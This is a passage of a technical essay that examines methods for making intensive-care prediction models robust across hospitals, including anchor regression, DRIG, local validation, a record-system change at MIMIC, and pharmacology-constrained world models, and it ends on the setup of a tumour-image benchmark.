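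$$X = t + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The noise terms and $H$ are independent with variance 1, and $t$ is how far a hospital's policy raises or lowers the dose. Half the training data have $t=1$ and half have $t=-1$. A predictor $bX$ has mean squared error $(1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1$, and anchor regression chooses $b = (\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$.

| Shift $t$ at the new hospital | Pooled training ($\gamma=1$, $b\approx1.67$) | Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$, $b\approx1.29$) | Causal weight ($b=1$) |
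|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5 |

With $\gamma=5$, the guarantee covers shifts up to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ times the training size, and no other weight on $X$ has a lower worst-case error over that range. Pooled training has a lower error when the shift is small. The causal weight has the same error for every shift size, but it is the best of the three only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

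### What the guarantee leaves out

Anchor regression would not help the invented hospitals that differ in how strongly staff respond to organ failure. There, every variable has mean 0 in every hospital, so the mean residuals are zero whatever the weights, and every $\gamma$ gives the same answer as pooled training. The theorem covers only added constants, not changes in $a$. (A related method called DRIG also uses differences in variance.)

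Anchor regression does help if the invented hospitals differ in how sick their patients are. When the constant added to organ failure had variance 1 across hospitals and $a$ was 1, pooled training put one third of the weight on the severity of infection and two thirds on test orders. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ puts one seventh on severity and six sevenths on test orders. At a hospital whose patients are two units sicker, its error is 0.84, compared with 1 for pooled training and 5 for the causal predictor.

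So the method moves away from the causal predictor in this case and relies more on the effect of the outcome. It has learned that test orders follow changes in how sick patients are, which makes it more vulnerable if staff practice changes instead. With $a=-1$ and patients of average sickness, its error would be 7.1, compared with 5 for pooled training and 1 for the causal predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a related example in which a hidden cause shifts and the true causal effect predicts worse than all the alternatives they consider. Robustness to one intervention can reduce robustness to another, and testing on one held-out hospital measures robustness only to the mixture of interventions present there.

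Hospital data also depart from the theory in several other ways, the most important being that the noise isn't equal across databases. Londschien and colleagues found that errors differed far more between databases than between values of $\gamma$. The variance of log-lactate is also about 2.5 times as high in eICU as in SICdb, which is some evidence of unequal noise. When noise is unequal, the database with the largest error needn't be the one with the largest shift. The method may still reduce the error due to the shift, but the worst-case error over real databases may depend mostly on which one has the least predictable patients.

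The guarantee also covers only a few directions of shift. The averages of six databases can differ in at most five independent directions, while the models had 100 to 200 inputs, so a new hospital can easily shift in a direction that the guarantee doesn't cover.

The team's main models were also not linear. The team developed a version called anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to a sum of 1,000 small decision trees, but the theorem doesn't extend to it. As a practical safeguard, trees predict a constant outside the range of the training data, whereas a linear model keeps extrapolating.

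The theory requires that nothing about the patient influence the anchor. Londschien and colleagues deliberately broke this rule by using diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. They also tried an anchor that gives each patient a separate category. For predicting lactate with linear models, every anchor tested could reduce the error on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. They take the result for diagnosis codes as a sign that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions. But if marking individual patients also works, the benefit may not come specifically from learning how hospitals differ, which weakens the causal explanation.

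### The best γ and the γ a developer would choose

For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by around 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by around 3% on PICdb. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb. For kidney injury, the team used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as a model catches more of the events. This area rose by about 1% on some databases and 4% on PICdb. For lactate and circulatory failure, performance improved on only some databases, often the three the team had set apart.

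These figures show how much a well-chosen $\gamma$ could reduce error. The team trained models with many values of $\gamma$ and plotted the error of each on the target database. The gain is the difference in error between pooled training and a better point on that curve. Plotting the curve requires outcomes from the target. The best point can't be worse than pooled training, because pooled training ($\gamma=1$) is on every curve.

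The same allowance would have improved the results of the earlier four-database study, where risk extrapolation did better than pooled training for kidney injury on HiRID but worse on MIMIC. A developer who could look at each target and choose the better method would keep the gain and avoid the loss. Londschien and colleagues call their result "a rare finding of success" in this field, but part of the contrast with the earlier study arises because only their results include this allowance.

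The team chose $\gamma$ without using the target, through leave-one-environment-out cross-validation. They held out each core database in turn and took the value with the lowest average error on the held-out databases. This typically gave a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. A developer who followed this procedure would therefore miss part of the possible gain on PICdb, where it was largest.

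The chosen $\gamma$ is small because of the protocol. Under the linear model, the average error over a group of hospitals is lowest when $\gamma$ equals their average squared shift divided by that of the training hospitals. Suppose all the databases are equally large, and their shifts are independent draws from one distribution along a single direction. The expected squared shift of a sixth database from the mean of five training databases is then 1.5 times the average for those five, so the rotation should give a $\gamma$ of about 1.5. More patients or a finer grid of values wouldn't change this, because the rotation correctly measures how far the core databases lie from one another.

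PICdb is much further away. The core databases' averages for log-creatinine have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while PICdb's average is 0.58 below that mean, or about ten standard deviations. Because $\gamma$ multiplies squared shifts, covering this distance would take a $\gamma$ of about 100. The calculation is crude, since the models know each patient's latest creatinine and can already account for much of the difference. But it shows why no one could tell from adult units in Europe and America that $\gamma$ might need to be this large.

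The same applies to any setting that a developer tunes by rotation, including how strongly to penalise complicated models or which inputs to leave out. If the hospitals in the rotation are similar, the developer will choose settings that suit hospitals like them.

The obvious remedies have problems too. A developer could minimise the worst error in the rotation instead of the average, but if some databases were noisier than others, the hardest one to predict would determine the result whether or not it had shifted. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest setting $\gamma$ from prior knowledge of how large future shifts will be. That knowledge would not be enough, because in the linear models for creatinine and lactate the best $\gamma$ also depended on ordinary regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small. When the team made that penalty ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$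 fell by a factor of about ten.

### Scores in units of local patients

Databases differ so much in how predictable their patients are that a 1% reduction in error may not be negligible, and a 3% reduction may not be three times as good. Londschien and colleagues therefore converted each score into the number of patients from the target database that a local model would need in order to match the external model's score there.

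To find out, they drew random groups of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target's training data and fitted a model to each group alone. They repeated this 20 times for each size and took the median score. The external model's value, measured in local patients, is the group size at which the median reached that model's score. This extends the four-database study's comparison with a local model by measuring how much local data is needed to match the external model.

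Converting the gains into numbers of local patients changes which ones look important. On PICdb, where the percentage gain was largest, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external models for creatinine, whether or not those models used the anchor penalty. Measured in local patients, the most impressive gains were those of anchor boosting on MIMIC-III and linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, where a hospital would have needed about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match pooled training.

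A simple learning curve shows how a small percentage reduction in error can be worth so many patients. Suppose a local model trained on $n$ patients has an error of $L_\infty + c/n$, where $L_\infty$ is the lowest error that unlimited local data would allow. An external model with error $E$ is then worth $c/(E - L_\infty)$ patients. A change in training that halves the avoidable error, $E - L_\infty$, doubles this number. When the external model is close to the limit, that half can be 1% of its total error. On PICdb, the external model was so far from the limit that a 3% reduction in total error removed only a small part of the avoidable error.

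The amount of data per patient still varies between databases. SICdb has about 23 lactate predictions per patient and eICU fewer than 3, so a local model learns more from each SICdb patient. SICdb appeared to be the most dissimilar of the core databases by this measure, perhaps partly because its patients come with more data, at least for lactate and circulatory failure.

### When external data stop being useful

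The same curves show that the best approach for a hospital depends on how many local patients it has data on. With very few, it does best to use the external model unchanged (domain generalisation). With more, it should refit the external model on its own patients (domain adaptation). With enough, it can ignore the external data and train its own model.

For a linear model, refitting means minimising

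$$\sum_{i}(y_i - X_i b)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert b - b_{\text{source}}\rVert^2$$

over the local patients, where $b_{\text{source}}$ holds the external model's weights. A large $\alpha$ keeps the new weights close to the external ones, and a small $\alpha$ lets the local data decide. For boosted trees, the team kept the questions that each tree asks and updated only the values at the ends of its branches, since estimating those takes less data than finding new questions. They chose both $\gamma$ and the amount of refitting by cross-validation on the local patients, so the problem of choosing $\gamma$ blind disappears once a hospital has some outcomes of its own.

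For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and the outcome. They stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. The upper figures are uncertain because four of the six core databases have fewer than 30,000 patients for any of the outcomes, and the team extended the curves beyond the available data where necessary. For predicting lactate or creatinine in PICdb, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

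Going by these numbers, an intensive-care unit with 500 past patients would probably do better with the external model than with its own if the unit resembles most of the core databases, and worse if it resembles PICdb. The rotation over core databases can't show which of these a new hospital resembles, but a few hundred local patients with known outcomes might.

### More data instead of a special method

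An alternative to designing robust training methods is to train a much larger model on much more data. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) trained ICareFM on 650,000 stays and over a billion measurements from hospitals in the United States, Europe and China. A foundation model learns general patterns from a large body of data before being applied to a particular task. ICareFM learned to predict the time until various events, which needs no labels beyond the records themselves. Burger and colleagues report that it outperformed conventional models and other recent foundation models, including on hospitals and outcomes it had not trained on.

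Londschien and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, compare the results. The foundation model's performance at new hospitals was worth several thousand local patients, similar to the figures for boosted trees. They also describe a square-root scaling law from the earlier work, in which quadrupling the external data improves performance about as much as doubling the local data. If this continues to hold, external data worth 2,000 local patients would have to grow a hundredfold, from 650,000 stays to 65 million, to be worth 20,000. Collecting more of the same data is therefore an inefficient way to make a model robust to new hospitals, though the law doesn't distinguish between adding patients from familiar hospitals and adding hospitals of a new kind.

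The source of the training data can also matter. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* compared health-record models from three institutions. The model from Stanford Medicine had a significantly higher AUROC on MIMIC than the one from SickKids, a children's hospital. It also did significantly better at SickKids than the model trained on MIMIC.

More recent results for ICareFM are better but harder to assess, because they come from an abstract that gives no scores. CAIM (2026), which runs a talk series at a Vienna hospital, published the abstract for an August 2026 talk by Moritz Fuchs on testing the model at the Robert Bosch hospital in Germany. By then the collection had grown to 16 datasets with over 1.1 million stays. After adaptation in stages, ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 of the hospital's stays. Londschien and colleagues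 expected external data to stop helping before a hospital had that many stays of its own, so the point at which it stops helping probably depends on the type of model. Because ICareFM was adapted to the hospital, the result is weak evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that installs it unchanged.

Others doubt that the field is ready for such models. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (*Critical Care Medicine*, January 2026) notes that researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models to support decisions in intensive care, but only a handful have been used in patient care and even fewer have gone through rigorous clinical trials.

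### Should local validation replace the test?

A hospital that can check a model on its own patients may have little reason to care how the model did elsewhere. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation, which means testing on data from another institution, with recurring local validation. Their published letter, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), argues that external validation has taken on a role it wasn't meant to have. Studies of a model's usefulness in practice are supposed to follow it, but researchers rarely do them, so external validation becomes the last test before deployment, and many people treat it as conclusive evidence that a model is safe and reliable.

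Calls for site-specific validation have grown since, according to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of heart-ultrasound models. Each site would test a model's reliability before using it and keep testing it while it is in use. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues had already objected to broad generalisability as a goal. They argued that researchers who focus on it can overlook clinically useful models, and that the aim should be usefulness at the bedside.

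In the intensive-care results, the prediction interval for kidney injury from four databases was too wide to be useful to a fifth hospital, and the value of external data ranged from the equivalent of about 100 local patients to 15,000. A hospital can't learn where it falls in that range from an average over other hospitals, but it can find out with a local test. Repeating the test also detects changes over time, such as the new record system in Boston.

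Defenders of external validation mostly want to keep it alongside local checks. *From bedside to bench* considers it essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed, but accepts that researchers must repeat the test as patients and care change. *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care* likewise treats external validation, continual monitoring and randomised trials as important steps towards clinical use. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of models for breathing complications around surgery, ties the requirement to where the model will be used. For a model that will stay in one hospital, local data and data from a later period may be enough to show whether it performs well there, though not to justify using it on patients. Testing across institutions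 becomes particularly important when developers want the model to work in other hospitals.

This last position seems right, because the two tests serve different purposes. A hospital can use a local test to decide whether to use a particular model, while developers can use a held-out test, before approaching any hospital, to learn whether their way of training tends to produce models that transfer. Youssef and colleagues' objection is strongest against using a held-out test to decide whether a particular hospital should use a model.

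Recurring local validation and held-out testing also overlap more than the word "replace" suggests. When a hospital first scores an unmodified external model on its own patients, it is running a held-out test. If fifty hospitals did this and published the results, including the failures, developers would have a far better estimate of average risk than they could get by holding out each of nine databases in turn. Recurring local validation produces this evidence only if hospitals share their scores and record whether they adapted the model beforehand.

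A purely local approach is hardest for small hospitals. A hospital with only a couple of hundred patients cannot train a good model or estimate an AUROC precisely, so it relies more than larger hospitals on an external model and is less able to check it. Scores from similar hospitals are likely to remain a large part of its evidence about that model.

Local checks become harder to interpret once a model is in use. If an alarm for circulatory failure prompts staff to treat a patient early and the failure never happens, the alarm counts as false. A model that works well can therefore appear to get worse at the hospital that benefits from it. Testing on records from before the model was introduced avoids this problem, whether the records come from that hospital or another.

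## One unknown hospital shift against known interventions

Anchor regression learns only from differences between hospitals' averages. Hospitals can also differ in how much their records vary, for example because staff at one order tests more erratically. In *Causality-oriented robustness*, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) propose DRIG, a method that uses both kinds of difference. They tested it on patients from a new hospital, where nobody knew which mechanisms had changed, and on cells in which biologists had disturbed one known gene at a time. Both experiments use the same method, so comparing them shows what researchers gain from knowing the intervention.

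### Penalising differences in loss

For a linear predictor with weights $b$, let $R_e(b)$ be the mean squared error in environment $e$, and $R_{\min}(b)$ the lowest of these errors. DRIG minimises

$$R_{\min}(b) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\,\big[R_e(b) - R_{\min}(b)\big],$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. At $\gamma=0$ it fits only the environment with the lowest error, and at $\gamma=1$ it is pooled regression. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictors that do much worse in some environments than in the best one. An environment's mean squared error is the variance of the residuals plus the square of their mean, so the penalty responds to shifts in either. Anchor regression penalises only the mean.

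Suppose both of the invented training hospitals have $a=1$, but the noise $n$ in test ordering has variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Every variable still has mean 0, so anchor regression gives the same weights as pooled regression, two thirds on the severity of infection and one third on test orders. DRIG with $\gamma=5$ instead puts six sevenths on severity and one seventh on test orders.

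| Variance of $n$ at the new hospital | Pooled or anchor regression | DRIG ($\gamma=5$) | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.67 | 1.14 | 1 |

Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimises the worst-case error over a set of shifts in the noise, and that $\gamma$ controls the size of the set. In this example, the set covers variances of $n$ up to 6. With only two training environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG can protect against shifts in any direction if every variable's noise varies more in one environment than in the other.

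The proof requires the same equations in every environment, and a reference environment whose noise is the smallest in every direction. When these conditions fail, the penalty can lead to a worse predictor. In the original pair of hospitals, with $a=0.9$ and $a=1.1$, pooled regression has errors of about 0.56 and 0.46. With a large enough $\gamma$, DRIG gives weights of about 0.68 on severity and 0.66 on test orders, and an error of 0.68 in both hospitals. This equalizes the losses by raising both, and it relies more on the shortcut than pooled regression does. At $a=-1$, DRIG's error would be 4.2, compared with 3.5 for pooled regression.

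### Sixty-seven patients from one hospital

For the hospital test, Shen and colleagues predicted a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. They trained on 784 observations from eICU, using its four American regions as the environments, and tested on 67 observations from MIMIC-III, which comes from a Boston hospital that is not in eICU. The 31 inputs were 17 variables, such as age, creatinine and blood pressure, and 14 indicators of which values were missing.

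DRIG clearly outperformed anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled regression. Shen and colleagues plotted the test error against $\gamma$ and report that DRIG's advantage holds for any proper choice of $\gamma$, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky setting.

Shen and colleagues also remark that the assumption of a reference environment does not hold in these data. It would require one region to have the least variable noise in every combination of heart rate and the 31 inputs, and there is no reason to expect that. They prove a weaker version of the guarantee for environments that divide into a group with small shifts and a group with much larger ones, but nothing suggests that American regions divide in this way. DRIG's success on MIMIC is therefore an empirical finding that the theory doesn't explain. One possible explanation involves the missing-value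 indicators. Missing values were replaced with zero, so a region that leaves more values blank also has inputs that vary more, and DRIG may have learned to allow for differences in record-keeping.

With 67 observations, the test error itself is uncertain. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a mean squared error estimated from $n$ patients has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{2/n} = \sqrt{2/67} \approx 17\%.$$

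A 95% interval then extends about a third of the estimate in either direction. Heart rates probably produce some unusually large errors, which would widen the interval.

Comparing two methods on the same patients, as Spathis and Hyland recommended for eICU, can be much more precise, because a patient whose heart rate suddenly doubles will give both methods a large error. If the two methods have about the same accuracy and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference, relative to the mean squared error, is

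$$2\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/n}.$$

If the two methods are tested on separate groups of 67 patients, the correlation $\rho$ is 0 and the standard error is 24%, so one method would have to be almost 50% better for the difference to be clear. If both are tested on the same 67 patients, the standard error falls to 7.6% at $\rho=0.95$ and 3.4% at $\rho=0.99$. Correlations this high are plausible for two linear models with the same inputs.

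Shen and colleagues plotted the spread of squared errors over the 67 observations for each method, and DRIG's largest errors were smaller than those of its competitors. The plot doesn't show whether DRIG's errors were smaller on the same patients. Plotting the 67 differences in squared error between DRIG and a competitor, with an interval for their mean, would make better use of the data. That interval would still cover only the uncertainty from having few test patients, not how much the weights might change with a different sample of 784 training observations.

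### Fifty known gene perturbations

The single-cell experiment used measurements of gene activity in individual human cells. Shen and colleagues kept the ten most active genes and predicted the activity of one from the other nine. Their training data consisted of 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells each. In each of those environments, biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disturb one of the ten genes. The undisturbed cells are a natural reference environment, which the hospital data lacked.

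Disturbing genes outside the ten gave hundreds of possible test environments, and the team picked the 50 in which a regression fitted only to undisturbed cells did worst. As $\gamma$ increased, DRIG's highest error across the 50 environments fell, as did the other quantiles of its errors, with little further change beyond a $\gamma$ of about 5. Anchor regression followed the same pattern but generally had a higher worst-case error, and group DRO did worse than either. DRIG also had the lower error in most individual environments.

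With this many environments, researchers can relate a method's performance to the strength of the shift. As $\gamma$ increased, the error fell steadily in some environments, fell and then rose in others, and rose from the start in the rest. Shen and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of strong, moderate and weak interventions, respectively, in line with their theory. The hospital test produced only one such curve, which isn't enough to tell whether DRIG works well for new hospitals in general or whether MIMIC happens to differ from the eICU regions by an amount that DRIG handles well.

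All the cells came from the same project, so a different instrument or a different definition of the outcome is an unlikely cause of a rise in error, though either could cause one at a new hospital. The biologists also control the cells, so if a method fails when a particular gene is disturbed, they can repeat that experiment or look for other genes with the same effect. A team whose model fails on MIMIC can't change Boston's treatment policies one at a time to match those of the eICU hospitals and see which one mattered.

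The average result covers only the 50 hardest environments, which favours any method designed for large shifts. The team's own examples include environments where a higher $\gamma$ increased the error. The result is closer to a test of worst-case risk than to an estimate of average risk, which a random sample of the hundreds of environments available would have given. The interventions were "known" only in the sense that the biologists knew which gene they had disturbed, not how the disturbance would spread to the ten genes in the data.

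### A new record system in one hospital

Few hospitals can experiment on their own records, but hospitals sometimes make a large change on a known date. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of the MIMIC databases, replaced a record system called CareVue with one called MetaVision. The public version of MIMIC-III disguises the dates, so most researchers had trained and tested models on a mixture of years. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true year of each admission and tested models on later years than they had trained them on.

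The switch from CareVue to MetaVision changed how staff's measurements reached the database. CareVue stored heart rate under the code 211, and MetaVision stored it under 220045. If a model takes each code as a separate input, its old heart-rate column is empty after the switch, even though nurses still measure heart rate. The same happens to the other inputs tied to the old system.

Nestor and colleagues used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 first stays in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die there and whether the stay would last more than three days. They compared the 181 raw codes with 68 groups they had defined by clinical meaning. For example, one group combined the two heart-rate codes, and another combined glucose from a finger prick with glucose from blood samples. For each test year, the models in the table below trained on all earlier years. The drop is the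 largest fall in AUROC from the first test year, 2003, to any later one.

| Model for predicting death | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network for incomplete data) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

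For length of stay, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with grouped codes. The models using raw codes got worse rapidly when the system changed, and most did not recover quickly even once their training data included the new system. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data.

Most of the 0.29 drop in AUROC came from differences in coding, because combining codes would not have recovered so much of it if changes in patients or treatments had caused it. The drops that remain after grouping could come from imperfect grouping or from changes in patients and care. Some of each drop is also chance, because each is the largest of several.

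Automatic alternatives worked less well. Compressing the raw inputs into 68 combinations with principal component analysis gave lower scores than using them unchanged. Matching codes by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. This makes sense if the main difficulty is knowing that two codes mean the same thing, because a statistical method trained only on CareVue data can't learn the connection to a code that isn't in that data.

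Comparing results before and after the 2008 switch gives weaker evidence than an experiment, because other things at the hospital may have changed that year. But the hospital and its surroundings stayed much the same, and the earlier years show how fast models were already deteriorating. Testing at a different hospital provides neither a similar setting nor that baseline.

Nestor and colleagues note that earlier work had used the same switch as a stand-in for moving between institutions. It isn't a good stand-in for most of the intensive-care results so far, because Rockenschaub and colleagues and the teams that followed converted their databases into common variables, which removed this intervention before testing. A high held-out score on harmonised data is therefore a guide to performance at the next hospital only if someone does the same conversion correctly there. If they leave a heart-rate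 column unmapped, the model could lose far more accuracy than the published test suggests.

The dated test also shows how much a random split can overstate performance on later data. When Nestor and colleagues mixed the years, the random forest with raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 on future years. With grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

### Separating age, disease, era and dose

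Researchers can also look for different types of shift within one database by dividing its patients in different ways. Xu, Konz and colleagues did this in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (October 2026). A world model in this setting predicts how a patient's vital signs will change under a given course of treatment. The study's main data were 20,128 MIMIC-IV stays for circulatory diseases. The researchers divided the patients by age, disease, era, vasopressor dose and sedative dose, then trained a model on each group and tested it on the other groups in the same division.

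The table gives the root mean square error, averaged over nine vital signs. The first results column is for models trained and tested on all types of patient. Persistence repeats the last measured value. PatchTST forecasts a series from its past, while the Causal Transformer is designed to predict outcomes under different treatments. CORAL is one of the domain-generalisation methods from the four-database study. PhysioWorld is the team's own model.

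| Model | All patients | Age | Disease | Era | Vasopressor dose | Sedative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 10.57 | 10.86 | 11.07 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| PatchTST | 8.93 | 9.68 | 9.18 | 8.92 | 12.15 | 11.60 |
| Causal Transformer | 9.08 | 9.72 | 9.30 | 9.05 | 10.45 | 10.28 |
| CORAL | 10.21 | 10.35 | 10.48 | 10.15 | 11.20 | 10.95 |
| PhysioWorld without its drug rules | 7.95 | 9.34 | 10.68 | 9.46 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
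| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 8.26 | 8.15 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

PatchTST was as accurate across eras as on all patients together, but less accurate than persistence across doses. The eras run from 2008 to 2019, all after the switch to MetaVision, so time within one record system seems to have had little effect on this model's accuracy. A single held-out score that mixed all five types of shift would have hidden this contrast.

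Xu and colleagues attribute the dose result to doctors giving more vasopressor to sicker patients, the same habit that motivated anchor regression. A model can therefore learn that a high dose predicts falling blood pressure, although the drug raises it. They report that every purely data-driven model they tested did worse under a shift in dose than under any shift in the patients. That holds for the models in the table, but a method that reweights patients by their probability of treatment had the same error, 10.55, under the disease shift as under the vasopressor shift, and a lower error under the sedative shift.

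The comparison between types of shift is also uneven. For dose, the team compared the lowest quarter of treated patients with the highest and left out the middle half. For age, they used five adjacent groups, so a model trained on patients in their fifties counts as shifted when tested on patients in their sixties. This design makes the dose shifts more extreme. Differences in the amount of training data explain less, because the team gave every group within a division the same number of admissions, and the dose groups had more than the age or disease groups.

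Dividing patients by dose narrows down what has changed, but it doesn't identify a single mechanism, because patients who needed a lot of vasopressor were also sicker than those who needed little. To isolate a change in dosing policy, researchers would need similar patients who received different doses, for instance because a hospital changed its sedation target on a known date.

PhysioWorld takes part of the mechanism from pharmacology. It makes two predictions for each patient, one with the recorded doses and one with the doses set to zero, and treats the difference as the drugs' effect. The model removes any effect that contradicts one of 70 rules about the direction of effects for 28 drugs, such as norepinephrine raising blood pressure, and learns the size of the effect from the data. This approach reduced the error by 8% to 12% compared with the best outside method for each type of shift.

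The team then changed the rules to see whether their content mattered. They scored each version by its skill, meaning how much it reduced the error relative to persistence. The correct rules gave a skill of 0.198 and no rules gave 0.053. Reversing every rule gave −0.058, which was worse than using no rules. Rules that the team inferred from the patient records agreed with pharmacology for only 48% of the drug effects and gave 0.005. The procedure evidently could not extract the right directions of effect from the records, and adding more patients treated in the same way might not help.

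They also set upcoming doses to zero. PatchTST's predictions then moved in the pharmacologically correct direction 36% of the time, compared with 86% for PhysioWorld. A held-out hospital score doesn't show this, since a model can predict vital signs accurately while treating a drug as a sign of illness. The test compares the direction of a prediction with textbook pharmacology, not with what happens to patients whose doctors withdraw a drug. PhysioWorld has that pharmacology built into its rules, although the team measured agreement at a stage where the rules don't guarantee it.

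Xu and colleagues used paired comparisons of the kind needed for the 67 MIMIC observations. They resampled the test patients 1,000 times and scored both methods on each resample. PhysioWorld's error for vasopressors was 0.23 lower than that of a variant that applies the drug rules only to the final prediction (95% interval 0.12 to 0.34). For era, the difference was 0.05, and the interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.11). They repeated the sedative comparison in four other groups of patients, three from the MIMIC databases and one from a surgical centre in Seoul. PhysioWorld did better in all four, but every interval included zero. They therefore claim a consistent ordering of the methods but no clear win in any single group.

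### A gain of 2.3 points at one hospital

Zhang and Li (2026) use the ordinary held-out test in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, a March preprint. They want a model to keep information about the patient's body and discard information about hospital practice. Their training method penalizes the model when a separate network can tell from the model's internal representation which hospital a patient came from. A second penalty applies when the best way to predict the outcome from that representation differs between hospitals.

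A network trained with two penalties on three hospital systems had an AUROC of 0.842 on a fourth, compared with 0.819 for the same network without the penalties. With only one penalty, the AUROC was 0.831 or 0.834, depending on which was used. Using both penalties reduced calibration error from 0.055 to 0.039. A simple classifier could identify a patient's hospital from the network's representation 39.7% of the time, down from 72.1%.

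The methods and results sections don't name the hospitals or the dataset. They report no patient counts, uncertainty intervals or results from repeated training, and only one hospital system is used for testing. They describe three prediction tasks (death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours) but give a single AUROC for each method, without explaining how the tasks were combined.

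Nobody can tell whether the 2.3-point gain is more than chance without knowing the number of patients. For a test set of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.82 is about 2.6 points by a standard approximation. If the two models' AUROCs have a sampling correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 1.7 points, so a 2.3-point gain could plausibly be chance. With 10,000 patients and 1,000 deaths, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 points, and the same gain would be clearly more than chance.

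The fall in hospital recognition is also hard to judge. If the three hospitals were equally large, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but if one supplied 40% of the patients, always guessing that one would match the classifier's 40% accuracy. A more flexible classifier might recover information about the hospital that a simple one misses.

Making hospitals unrecognisable isn't always desirable either. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and 5% die in one and 15% in the other. A representation that perfectly revealed who would die, and nothing else, would still let someone guess the hospital correctly 55% of the time. Reducing that to 50% would require discarding information about death. Zhang and Li's model of the data assumes that hospital practice affects the records but has no direct effect on the outcome. The lack of a direct effect is doubtful for readmission,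 which depends partly on when a hospital chooses to send patients home.

Even if the gain at the fourth hospital is real, the same method could reduce performance at a fifth, as the kidney-injury results for risk extrapolation show. A team that had held out only HiRID would have reported a gain three times as large as Zhang and Li's, even though the method seriously reduced performance on two other databases.

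Success at one held-out hospital is weak evidence about other hospitals. Let $p$ be the share of hospitals at which a new method beats the old one. If the held-out hospitals are drawn independently at random, the probability that the new method wins at all $k$ of them is $p^k$. The lowest $p$ compatible with $k$ wins out of $k$ at the usual 5% level is therefore $0.05^{1/k}$, which is 0.05 for a single hospital.

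| Hospitals tested, all won | Lowest compatible share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 50 | 94% |

A win at one held-out hospital rules out almost nothing about how often the method helps at other hospitals, however many patients the hospital has. A clear loss does disprove the claim that the method is better everywhere. With enough patients, the test can also establish which of two models predicts better at that hospital, which may be all its doctors need to know. Zhang and Li had four hospital systems and could have held out each in turn, which would have taken three more rounds of training. Even four wins, treated as independent, would have been consistent with the method helping at slightly fewer than half of all hospitals.

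## Tumour images from five hospitals: fixed splits, model selection and leakage

Zhang and Li didn't name their dataset or hospitals, so another team can't try a competing method on the same patients. A public benchmark with a fixed split avoids this, because everyone trains on the same hospitals and tests on the same one. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten such benchmarks for different kinds of data. One, Camelyon17-WILDS, uses microscope images from five hospitals in the Netherlands.

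### Slides, patches and stains

The images show lymph-node tissue from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. Pathologists outlined the tumours on 50 slides, ten from each hospital. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into 455,954 square patches, each 96 pixels wide. A model has to predict whether the central 32-by-32-pixel square of a patch contains any tumour. Each hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

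| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | the same 3 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation hospital | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test hospital | 1 | 10 | 85,054 |

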